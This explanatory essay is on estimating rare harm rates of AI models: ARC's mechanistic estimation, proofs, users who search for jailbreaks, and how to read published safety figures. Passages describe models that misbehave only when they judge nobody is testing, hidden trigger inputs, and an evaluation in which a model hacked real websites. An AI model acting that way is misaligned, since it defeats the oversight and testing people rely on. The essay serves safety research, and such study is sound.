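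The conjecture is bold. It implies, for instance, that we can estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and both programs' strategies at least as well as by having them play.

### Random weights and trained weights

ARC's main result of 2026 is that the principle holds for one kind of untrained network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. They chose the weights at random. The task was to estimate one particular network's average output, over inputs that follow a standard Gaussian, from its weights.

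Their method extends the Gaussian one by also tracking higher cumulants, which are zero for a Gaussian and measure how other distributions differ from it. They proved that, for networks n numbers wide with a fixed number of layers, the method can be about n times faster than sampling when the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers networks whose non-linear steps are polynomials.

In experiments with width 256 and the more usual step that replaces negatives with zero, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, tracking more cumulants made the method less efficient than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because its code hasn't been optimised.

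Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events, estimating how often a value in the last of a network's four hidden layers rises above 3. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 ordinary runs, they got within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, or about 1.8 in a million. Sampling needs more than 6 million ordinary runs to be that accurate. Their method outperformed the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

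In one very favourable case, people can now estimate a one-in-a-million rate from the weights with reasonable accuracy, without sampling inputs. The guarantee covers the average error over random choices of weights, so it provides little assurance about a network that someone has selected for its behaviour. It also requires a formula for D, so it doesn't apply when D is known only through a log of users' questions.

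ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Training can make particular high-order departures from a Gaussian very important, and the present method cannot identify which ones to track. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, which describes a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, matching sampling on most of the larger ones would be a major breakthrough. One of these larger networks has 432 parameters, while current language models have billions. ARC has launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its methods for random networks.

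### A proof over all inputs

A proof can establish that no input in a stated set leads to a harmful output. The harm rate is then zero for every D that contains only inputs from that set, however likely each one is. Proof is the only method here that can make part of the uncertainty about D irrelevant.

Running the 20-bit network on all 1,048,576 inputs would be a proof of this kind. A proof from the weights can be much shorter. In the simple version, an input whose first bit differs from the harmful one can reach a total of at most 10, and harm requires 11, so half of all inputs are harmless. A device that always sets the first bit to the harmless value therefore has a harm rate of exactly zero, and its owner can establish this without knowing anything about the other 19 bits.

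For larger networks, a common technique gives each number a range and works out the widest range possible at each layer. If the harm score's final range lies entirely below the cut-off, the proof is complete. Much like the layer-by-layer estimate, this technique ignores relations between numbers. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, it gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Ignoring a relation can make a range too wide and cause the proof to fail, but it can't produce a proof that a harmful network is harmless.

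The ranges usually become too wide to be useful in big networks, and exact methods can be too slow. The earlier network causes harm whenever its input satisfies a logical formula, so deciding whether any input is harmful means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. Nobody knows a method that does this efficiently for every formula. Estimating r(D) accurately for every possible network is at least as hard.

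A chatbot that samples its replies can't have a harm rate of exactly zero, so the most useful theorem for it would be an upper limit on h(x). If someone proved that h(x) is at most one in a million for every input x, r(D) would also be at most one in a million for every D. The theorem would cover only what the detector counts as harm, so if the detector is itself a language model, the theorem would not cover harmful replies that the detector fails to recognise.

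### From the written-down D to real queries

All these results are about the D that somebody wrote down, except for a proof that covers every input users can send. For example, an exact value of r(D) for random Spanish tokens is no evidence about what Spanish customers will ask.

One possible bridge is to make D very wide. Write D′ for the distribution of real queries, and suppose that no query is more than k times as likely under D′ as under D. Then

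r(D′) = Σ D′(x) × h(x) ≤ k × Σ D(x) × h(x) = k × r(D)

If k is 1,000, showing that r(D) is at most one in a billion would guarantee that r(D′) is at most one in a million. This helps explain why Wu and Hilton care about probabilities far too small to measure in ordinary testing. They suggest choosing a D broad enough to give a nonzero probability to any input that could arrive in deployment.

But k can be enormous. If tokens are drawn uniformly at random, a particular 100-token question has a probability of about 10^-470. If one real query in a thousand is that question, k is at least 10^467. No analysis of the weights can show that k is only 1,000, because the weights don't determine what people will ask. Showing that would require evidence about users, such as logs.

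| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it leaves unknown, besides whether D matches deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Draws from D, a detector, N runs | r(D) with a known margin of error | Rates far below 1/N |
| Importance sampling over inputs | D as a formula, and a distribution q that favours harm | r(D) | Harmful inputs that q almost never draws |
| Importance sampling over replies | One query, and a less safe model | h(x) for that query | Other queries, and harmful replies that the less safe model rarely gives |
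| Approach in steps | D as a formula, and a graded measure of severity | r(D) for severe behaviour | Harm without milder forms that lead up to it |
| Logit path extrapolation | One query or test procedure, and a less safe variant | An estimate of h(x), or of how often the procedure finds harm | Whether the line stays straight up to the original model |
| QLD | Internal activity on draws from D | An estimate of r(D) | Whether the two parts are really independent |
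| Mechanistic estimate | The weights, and D as a formula | An estimate of r(D) | Structure that the estimator missed, which may be most of it in a trained network |
| Proof over all inputs in a set | The weights, the set, and an exact definition of harm | A limit on r(D) for every D within the set | Inputs outside the set, and harm outside the definition |

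## Cases in which the inputs depend on the network

A tax deadline changes which questions people send a chatbot, whatever the chatbot's weights are. When inputs don't depend on the network, researchers can study the users and the weights separately, then combine the results. This doesn't work if people choose their inputs because of how the network responds to them, or if the weights contain information about what people will send.

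The third person needs one set of credences that covers both the network's inputs and its responses. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the centre's plans, describes subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, about both empirical and logical facts. The gambler might think there is a 52% chance that a party will win the next election and a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of π is even, and see no correlation between the two. But a network's responses may be strongly correlated with its inputs.

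Let e be one possibility for the facts outside the network, such as who its users are and what they want. Let f be one possibility for how the network responds to every input. The overall probability of harm on the next query is then

P(harm) = Σ_{e,f} P(e, f) × Σ_x D(x | e, f) × h(x | f)

Here P(e, f) is the joint credence, meaning the credence that e and f are both true. D(x | e, f) is the probability that input x arrives in that case, and h(x | f) is its harm probability. If the inputs depend only on e, and learning e wouldn't change anyone's credence about f, the formula reduces to two separate averages for each input:

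P(harm) = Σ_x E[D(x)] × E[h(x)]

When those conditions fail, the correct value is this sum plus Σ_x Cov(D(x), h(x)). The sum of the covariances is positive if harmful inputs tend to be the ones that arrive.

That extra term can account for nearly all of the probability of harm. In the tangled version of the 20-bit network, suppose the clerk knows that exactly one string is harmful but has no idea which, and a user will send a single string repeatedly. If the user chose the string by tossing coins, the overall probability of harm is 1/1,048,576. If the user searched for the harmful string and found it, the probability is 1. In both cases, the clerk gives each string a credence of 1/1,048,576 of being harmful and the same credence of being the one sent. Only the joint credence, that a given string is both harmful and sent, differs.

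### Users who search for harmful inputs

Developers prepare for hostile users with adversarial training. A red team looks for inputs that cause harm, and the developers retrain the network until those inputs no longer do. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may put more resources into the search than the red team did, and that people often get around a system's safeguards shortly after its release.

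Suppose each attempt by a red team has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. There is a 90% chance that the team will find nothing in 1,000 attempts. If users then make a million similar attempts, at least one is practically certain to succeed, and one is enough because the person who finds a harmful input can post it for everyone else.

If someone publishes the 20-bit network's harmful string and 1% of queries use it, the harm rate rises from about one in a million to just over 1%. For a person who sends only that string, the rate is 100%. How soon this happens depends on what the searchers have access to. Someone who can only send queries needs about 524,000 attempts on average to find the string, while someone who has the readable version of the weights needs none.

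The distinction between empirical and logical uncertainty still applies here. How many people will search, and how hard, is an empirical question. Uncertainty about which string a particular search would find is logical, because the mathematician could calculate the result of every possible search method without learning whether anyone will search. So the credences about e and f can still be independent, P(e, f) = P(e) × P(f), but D now depends on both.

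The effect on the figure can be large. In Neyman's example, there is a 50% credence that one of N strings is harmful and a 50% credence that none is. Add a 10% credence that users would find any harmful string and make it 1% of the traffic, and assume that otherwise all strings are equally likely. With 20 input bits, the overall probability is

½ × (0.9 × 1/N + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0005

Multiplying the separate averages gives 1/(2N), or 0.48 in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 1,000.

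The 10% in this calculation is hard to support because it is a forecast of what strangers will do with a network they may not have seen yet. The developer can avoid this forecast by choosing a set of distributions and reporting the worst case, which is the highest r(D) in the set, instead of averaging r(D) over credences about D. For the 20-bit network, the set could contain every distribution in which the bits are independent and each bit's probability of being a 1 stays within some range.

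| Range for each bit's probability of being a 1 | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.95 in a million |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 37 in a million |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 12% |
| 0 to 1 | 100% |

These figures are the same whichever string is harmful, so the clerk can calculate them without running the network. They also hold no matter how D came to depend on the weights, as long as D stays inside the set, so nobody needs a joint credence.

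If the set contains every distribution, the worst case is the largest h(x), because an attacker can send that one input every time. For language models, this may be close to 1 for every product on the market, in which case it doesn't help anyone choose between them. The worst case is more informative if the set limits the attackers' share of the traffic. For example, if they send at most one query in 1,000, they can add at most one in 1,000 to the harm rate, by the earlier limit on the effect of changing D. If the ordinary harm rate is one in a million, measuring it more accurately would barely change this worst case.

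The worst case is the better figure when someone gains from the harm, can try again after each failure, and can pass on what worked. It is also better when even one harmful reply would be intolerable. The average is better for users who want to avoid the harm, since someone who wants a correct tax return has no reason to hunt for the one tax question in 10,000 that goes wrong. Most chatbots have both kinds of user, and an operator could reasonably report the worst case for those who seek the harm and the average for those who want to avoid it.

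The Alignment Research Center suggests a similar worst case for training. Developers would describe the inputs by a Gaussian, choose the means and covariances that give the highest estimated harm rate, and then train the network to lower that rate. But a Gaussian can be so narrow that it is almost a single point, and choosing the worst Gaussian is then practically the same as searching for one harmful input. The method would have to exclude very narrow Gaussians to add anything to that search.

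### Outputs that become inputs

The clerk had a list of all of tomorrow's inputs without having run the network. Nobody could have such a list for a chatbot that holds conversations, because the service resends the earlier conversation with each new message. Every input after the first in a conversation therefore contains the network's own replies, and a complete list of inputs would include every reply except the last one in each conversation.

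Suppose a different network runs in a loop with no users. It turns each string of 20 bits into another string of 20 bits, and software sends every output back as the next input. Exactly one string counts as harmful, and the loop starts from twenty 0s. The clerk knows all this but hasn't run the network. The clerk's uncertainty about which inputs will arrive is then entirely logical, and the mathematician could list them all in advance.

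If the clerk can do no better than treat the network as a randomly chosen function, the probability of a harmful output at any step is 1/1,048,576. The expected number of harmful outputs over 1,048,576 steps is one, the same as with coin-tossed inputs. But the probability of at least one harmful output is only about 0.12%, compared with 63% for coin-tossed inputs, because the loop repeats forever once any string comes up a second time. On average, this happens after only about 1,300 different strings. When the harmful string does appear, it appears about 800 times on average.

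Real conversations mix the two kinds of uncertainty. What a user types next is an empirical question, but it depends on the reply the user has just read, and that reply follows from the weights, the earlier messages and the seed. Let e include the seeds and how users would react to any reply, and let x_t(e, f) be the input that results at step t. If the speaker's credences about e and f are independent,

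P(harm at step t) = Σ_{e,f} P(e) × P(f) × h(x_t(e, f) | f)

A person who has only a distribution for step t and an average harm probability for each input can't compute this, because separate averages leave out the connection between early replies and later ones. A bad reply early on might lead to inputs that produce more bad replies.

The inputs can also come from another program. An agent that uses a calculator gets back numbers that anyone could in principle have worked out beforehand, whereas an agent that searches the web gets back whatever other people have written. Chess is a purer example, because the positions one program faces depend on its opponent's moves, so predicting which program wins requires understanding both. In the discussion following his *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the earlier paper on the presumption of independence, said that a chess program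 avoids some of the problems of an unknown input distribution, but that explaining the network itself would probably be just as hard as explaining a language model.

Even the training data can be computed. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that had no training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce all its weights. If such a network plays against a known program and the seeds are also known, hardly any empirical uncertainty remains.

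Developers could try to get the same advantage for a chatbot by having another network write the queries. That would make r(D) a mathematical constant, but whether the second network writes like real users would still be an empirical question.

So the distinction also holds when there is feedback. But then which inputs arrive depends on what the network does, so we can no longer treat "Which inputs will arrive?" as an empirical question and "What will the network do?" as a logical one.

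### Inputs that only the network recognises

Some inputs are easy to recognise but very hard to produce. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is quicker than finding the two factors of 8,051, and if the number had hundreds of digits, finding its factors might be impossible in practice. The Alignment Research Center is concerned about a network that behaves well on every input its testers can write but causes harm on some input of this kind. The center's examples are the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that people will probably solve one day, and a state of the world that the network can predict better than its testers can.

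More testing doesn't help if the harm depends on an input that the testers can't write, because the harm rate on their own input distribution is then practically zero. Even an exact calculation of that rate would only confirm this. More testing would help if the network caused harm at a constant low rate whatever the input. At a rate of one in 10 million, a network has a 90% chance of passing a million tests and would still produce about 100 harmful replies to a billion real queries, but testers who could run a few hundred million tests would notice the problem.

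As one remedy, the centre considers widening the distribution by adding noise to the training inputs. The harmful input may then have a minute probability, as with any very wide distribution. If noise flips each bit of a 20-bit string with probability 0.1, the chance of producing a particular harmful string that differs from the original in ten places is about 3.5 in 100 billion. For an input with hundreds of digits, the probability would be far too small to be useful for estimation or training.

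The centre is more hopeful about less extreme cases. A network that behaves well only when an input looks like a test will probably misjudge some inputs, so it should cause harm on test inputs more often than a network with no such behaviour. A good enough method for estimating very low probabilities could detect the difference. But a network that looks for the correct solution to a hard puzzle will almost never misjudge an input, so the centre accepts that these methods won't catch every case.

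The uncertainty about such an input divides as it did for a hidden trigger phrase. Let B be the logical claim that the network responds harmfully to this input, and A the empirical claim that the input arrives while the network is in use. Then

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Suppose a developer has a credence of 1% in B and 20% in A. If the two were independent, the credence in harm would be 0.2%. But a network that responds to a special input may do so because its training data suggested that the input would turn up. The developer might therefore reasonably have a credence of 80% in A given B, which makes the credence in harm 0.8%. The network's weights are evidence that the input will arrive, even though they don't cause it to arrive.

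For this reason, the Alignment Research Center aims to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If the weights contain information that a particular harmful input is coming, the estimate of the harm rate should use it. This is easier than predicting the future unaided, because the estimate needs only the information already in the weights.

It is also vague. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher whose three critical posts ARC recommends to its readers, spent more than a year there without finding out exactly what it means for the model to "know" such a thing. If it means a probability that the network uses in planning, extracting that probability seems to Matolcsi like the older problem of eliciting what a network has learned, which ARC hasn't solved. Spreading a distribution through the layers doesn't obviously help, because the information is in the single run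 of the network in which the planning happens.

### Weights fitted to data

Every trained network contains some information about its inputs, even if it is not adversarial. Training adjusts the weights to fit a body of data, so the weights are evidence about what that data contained and often about what users will send later.

According to ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the weights "screen off" the training process. One should be able to explain anything the network does from its weights and the properties of its input distribution, without asking how the weights came about. This is right for the mathematician, who can calculate every response. It doesn't make the weights irrelevant to the other half of the explanation. A person who is unsure about D can learn about it from weights w by Bayes' theorem:

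P(D | w) ∝ P(D) × P(w | D)

Using this formula may require an enormous calculation to work out what the weights imply about the data. The result is evidence about an empirical question but doesn't settle it, because next year's users could differ from the people whose texts are in the training data.

The dependence can also lower the overall probability of a harmful reply. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 1% or 10% of users will ask about tax, and believes that the training data had the same mix as the future traffic. Training on more tax questions might make the network better at answering them. Suppose it would give a harmful reply to 1 in 10,000 tax questions if they were rare in the data and 1 in 50,000 if they were common, and would never give a harmful reply to any other question.

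| Share of tax questions | Harmful replies per tax question | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 50,000 | 2 in a million |

The joint credence is 50% on each row, so the overall probability is 1.5 in a million. Multiplying the average share, 5.5%, by the average failure rate, 6 in 100,000, gives 3.3 in a million, which is more than twice as high. The developer can easily tell the empirical column from the logical one, but it is a mistake to average them separately.

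### Can the data and the computation be pulled apart?

Matolcsi raised a harder version of this problem. Suppose a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama". An explanation that went beyond the training data would have to include American history, so it is sensible to accept this as an "empirical regularity" without explaining it further. But someone could also accept a model's good behavior in every test as an empirical regularity, and then the analysis of the weights would have established nothing about hidden harm. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities can be accepted without explanation.

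In the discussion under the posts, a researcher at ARC initially thought a theory of explanations for neural networks might be useful even if this problem remained open. Matolcsi disagreed, and after talking to colleagues, the researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the empirical part, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The one possible exception was estimating rare outputs when both the input distribution and the definition of catastrophe are fully formal. Nearly all the experiments on estimating r(D) from a written-down distribution use this setting, but the researcher didn't find it an especially compelling application.

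Christiano took a bolder position in 2026. ARC no longer accepts brute facts about computation, not even the value of a queen in chess, and thinks everything in a purely computational system should be explainable. Empirical regularities would be needed only for data from an unknown distribution. Christiano said that the conceptual line between learning about the data distribution and testing computational machinery was now fairly clear, but that separating the two in practice would take real work. Matolcsi replied but was no longer close enough to the research to argue the point.

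The two sides are therefore closer than they may sound. The concession was that realistic uses need facts about data, and Christiano later claimed that one can say which facts those are. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano also accepted that people will need machine learning to describe the real world, since nobody can write such a description by hand, and that how well the learned description holds up on new data then matters.

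An example from ARC shows what successfully separating the two uncertainties would look like. The inputs follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation and an unknown mean. One estimates the mean from samples, then calculates the network's average output from its weights and the estimated curve. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network causes harm whenever the input exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million inputs. A sample of 10,000 inputs will almost certainly contain no harmful ones, so counting them gives an estimate of zero. But the same sample gives the mean to within about 0.01, which is enough to calculate the harm rate to within about 5%.

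This precision depends on assuming that the inputs follow a bell curve even far from the mean, where the sample has no data. No one has a comparable formula for users' questions. ARC says it has spent very little time on real data, although it now sees the subject as a series of definite technical questions. Christiano counts the separation among ARC's most ambitious goals and estimates about a 10% chance of reaching them before AI systems make the researchers' work obsolete.

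ARC treats data and weights differently because training has adjusted the weights to look good to the people measuring them, while nature hasn't adjusted the data that way. Nobody can calculate how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships, so one has to measure it, and sampling is a safe way to do so. Christiano adds an argument from simplicity. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, which takes up a tiny part of the weights, whereas the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. No reasonable learning method would adopt a hypothesis as elaborate as a process that draws inputs at random and discards any on which the model misbehaves, although the data could in theory come from one.

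These arguments are persuasive for ordinary traffic but weak for hostile traffic. People who attack a chatbot run such a process in reverse, by sending queries, discarding the ones that get a harmless reply and sharing the rest. A full description of this process is complicated because it includes the whole network, but anyone with an account can easily carry it out. If a description of users is learned from logs that predate the attacks, it would give the shared queries almost no weight.

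## How to read published figures about rare harm

Developers publish many numbers that sound like harm rates, but hardly any are values of r(D) for ordinary users. To interpret one, a reader needs to know its unit, which inputs the testers used, how many replies they drew for each input, and whether the number is a measured frequency, a forecast of one, or a credence.

### A refusal rate on jailbreaks

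A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, "On our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests". The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The other 8.5% is a frequency, but it isn't the probability that a hacker gets help, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer. OpenAI also runs separate safety classifiers and looks for abuse afterwards. The figure also doesn't apply to ordinary customers, because few of them send jailbreaks.

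The percentage doesn't show how many replies OpenAI sampled for each request, which matters because attackers can try again. If every request has an 8.5% chance of getting through on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 59% of the time. If 8.5% of the requests always get through and the rest never do, repeating a request makes no difference.

The share of requests that got past the model fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of almost five. This comparison is fair only if the testers didn't choose jailbreaks because they had worked on Sol. If they did, Sol's rate would be high partly because of that choice, and Astra would have had an easier test.

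Developers sometimes describe where such inputs come from. OpenAI says that Astra responds more safely than Sol to "challenging requests drawn from production and adversarial human red-teaming". Some of these requests came from real users, but OpenAI selected difficult ones, so they don't follow the distribution of real traffic.

The same network can also do better in one product than another. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat website, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. The website's system prompt includes safety guidance.

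A report of no failures should also state how many attempts were made. Anthropic writes of another model, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1". If the attempts were independent draws from a fixed distribution D, finding no such jailbreak in 100 attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of 3%. Skilled attackers don't make independent draws, so even the number of attempts would be only a rough guide. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

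### Shares of real users and messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that "around 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0 ..." show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These frequencies in real traffic describe D, not the network's responses. They would be the same if ChatGPT had answered every one of those messages perfectly.

The figure for users is seven times the figure for messages, which shows how much the choice of reference class matters. For suicide, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but OpenAI defined them differently. It counted users whose conversations had explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but for messages it also included suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how such messages are spread among users.

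A detector's errors can be as large as the rate it is meant to measure. Software that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would report a rate of 0.01% even if nobody had shown signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and warns that its estimates "may change materially".

It is tempting to turn the 0.01% into a harm rate. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 8% by 0.01% gives eight in a million:

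0.0001 × 0.08 = 0.000008

But the two factors come from different distributions. The 0.01% comes from real traffic, and the 8% from conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI says that its test error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". For real traffic, it reported that the rate of substandard replies had fallen by an estimated 65%, but gave neither the old rate nor the new one, so an outsider can't calculate r(D).

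The same announcement allows a comparison between improvement on the tests and improvement in use:

| Kind of conversation | Substandard replies on the test, before and after | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73%, then 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23%, then 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50%, then 3% | 94% | about 80% |

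In two areas the improvement looked larger in the tests than it was in use, and in the third it looked slightly smaller. This assumes that both comparisons start from the same earlier version of GPT-5, which seems likely. It is also uncertain what counts as a bad reply, because clinicians whom OpenAI asked to rate replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A failure rate of 8% could change a lot if the automatic grader followed a different expert's judgment.

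A figure in a launch announcement may look like a measured frequency but be a forecast. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions". It published this on the day it released the model, before there was any general public use to count, so the figure was a forecast of public use, whatever earlier data it was based on. The figure also includes triggers on harmless requests. For a session of 20 independent queries, 5% per session would be about 0.26% per query.

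Some alarming numbers are counts rather than rates. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a safeguard failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The 133 million is the number of chats without the protection. To calculate a harm rate, one would also need to know how many of those chats gave dangerous help. That rate might not apply to other people, whose chats may differ greatly from contractors'.

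### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic expresses its overall assessments of catastrophic risk in words. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found "a very low, but not completely negligible, risk" that a model's misaligned actions (roughly, those against its developers' intentions) would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "Very low but not negligible" in February 2026 and the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April. In August it raised the level to "low".

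These levels aren't measured per query or per user. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August assessment defines risk as the total expected harm that safeguards don't prevent. The risk from each kind of misalignment is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that would get past the safeguards. The level therefore combines a credence with a judgement of how bad the outcome would be.

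Readers can assign very different numbers to factors that are described only in words. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This wording is consistent with a 1% probability of misalignment and a 70% reduction in the harm, which gives an expected harm of 0.003 times the harm at stake. It is also consistent with 5% and 55%, which gives 0.0225 times the harm at stake, more than seven times as much.

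"Pervasive" misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so tests would probably reveal it. Anthropic calls misalignment "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss, as in the 20-bit network with one harmful string. Anthropic also rates the expected harm from this kind as low, but with less confidence. Mowshowitz objects that the narrow condition might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Misalignment of that sort would be rare on test inputs but could be common in use.

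The change from "very low" to "low" may reflect greater uncertainty rather than more frequent harmful actions. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that its claims support a rating of very low, but "we assess risk to be only low due to increased uncertainty". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Both explanations can be true, because an incident can make people trust an argument less.

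Suppose a safety argument puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound, and at 1 in 100 if it is flawed. With 99% confidence in the argument, the overall probability is about 2 in 10,000. With 90% confidence, it is about 11 in 10,000, even though the probabilities for the sound and flawed cases are the same. Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty justifies the higher rating. He notes that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and that this is one component of the total, so the total could hardly be very low.

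Outside reviews can help a reader judge how well supported such a rating is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible". But it said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave a rating of "very low" to the risk that models would automate research and development with catastrophic results. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

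A record without incidents is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed them. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review. Three in 141,006 is about 21 per million, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4 to 62 per million. This frequency was measured on the tasks in that evaluation, so it is weak evidence of how often customers' agents would do the same.

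### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require any failure that could destroy a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret in their guidance as an average probability of about 10^-9 or less per flight hour. The figure is for one kind of failure, averaged over the expected flights of one type of aircraft.

Nobody got the target by counting failures of a particular system. The usual derivation starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributes a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems. It then allows for about 100 different failures that could each cause a catastrophe:

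10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9

Testers couldn't practically confirm such a rate by flying the aircraft before approval. For 95% confidence, they would need about 3 billion flight hours without the failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of individual parts and look for common causes that could make several fail together. For software, aviation relies on requirements for how developers write and check the code, because its guidance doesn't treat software failure rates like those of hardware.

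A chatbot's rate of one harmful reply per million isn't directly comparable with this target, even though the number is a thousand times larger. The chatbot's rate is per reply and the target is per flight hour, and a harmful reply is usually far less serious than the loss of an airliner. A service with a billion queries a day and a harm rate of one in a million would produce about 42 harmful replies an hour. Comparing that with aviation would require a common measure of harm and a clear choice between counting one aircraft and counting a whole fleet.

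### Half the tasks and one person's 10%

METR's time horizon, a measure introduced in March 2025, also mixes two sources of variation. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

A model with a time horizon of ten hours succeeds at METR's ten-hour tasks half the time. That rate could come from differences between tasks or between attempts at the same task. The model might always complete half of the tasks and never complete the rest, or it might have a 50% chance on each attempt at any of them. An employer who could recognise a successful result and allowed three attempts at each task would get 50% of the tasks done in the first case and 87.5% in the second.

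The time horizon alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. To find out, one would need each task's success rate over repeated attempts, analysed in the same way as the replies of networks A and B. In either case, the 50% success rate applies to METR's tasks, and an employer's ten-hour tasks may be harder or easier.

A personal estimate of extinction risk isn't a measured frequency, because there is no series of similar decades in which to count extinctions. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk above 10% within a decade. This is a credence about one event, and it covers future models, their users, governments and much else. It doesn't conflict with Hubinger's view that current models are low-risk, because most of the models it covers don't exist yet. Others can examine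 the reasons for the estimate or check how well Hubinger has forecast smaller events, but they can't test it by sending a model a million queries.

| Figure | Unit | Inputs or setting | Replies or attempts per input | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra refuses 91.5% | Request | Cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests | Not clear from the percentage | Measured frequency |
| 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania | Message | Real ChatGPT traffic | Not relevant, since it doesn't rate replies | Estimated frequency of a kind of input |
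| Safeguards trigger in less than 5% | Session | Fable 5's users | Whatever the session contains | Forecast for public use at launch |
| "Low" risk | None | Use of the models Anthropic assessed | None | Credence combined with severity |
| 10^-9 | Flight hour | Expected flights of one aircraft type | None | Target |
| 50% at the time horizon | Attempt at a task | METR's tasks | Depends on the test | Estimated frequency |
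| Above 10% | One decade | The world | None | Credence |

### The one-in-a-million claim, written out

Someone who says that a model has "a one-in-a-million chance of harmful output" could fill in this statement instead:

> Using [definition of harm], we estimate a harm rate of [rate] for [unit] drawn from [D] with [sampling settings]. We are [percentage] confident that the rate for [D] is below [limit]. If we are wrong, it could be as high as [higher rate]. We think there is a [percentage] chance that real use differs from [D] enough to raise the rate above [limit for real use].

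Suppose two honest speakers fill it in for the same network. One runs a tax chatbot and has logs of past queries. The other is a research group that has downloaded the weights but never seen a user's query. Both use the same harm detector.

| Part of the statement | Chatbot operator | Research group |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One reply to one message | One reply to one prompt |
| D | Messages drawn at random from last summer's logs | Tax questions from a published program |
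| Sampling settings | T = 1, with the product's standing instructions | T = 0, without standing instructions |
| Estimated rate | One in a million: 12 harmful replies in 12 million | One in a million, from importance sampling |
| Confidence in the rate for D | 99% that it is below 2 in a million | 80% that it is below 10 in a million |
| If that is wrong | Perhaps 3 in a million | Perhaps 30 in a million |
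| Doubt about real use | 20% credence that the tax deadline will raise the rate above 10 in a million | 50% credence that real questions would raise it above 10 in a million, mostly a guess |

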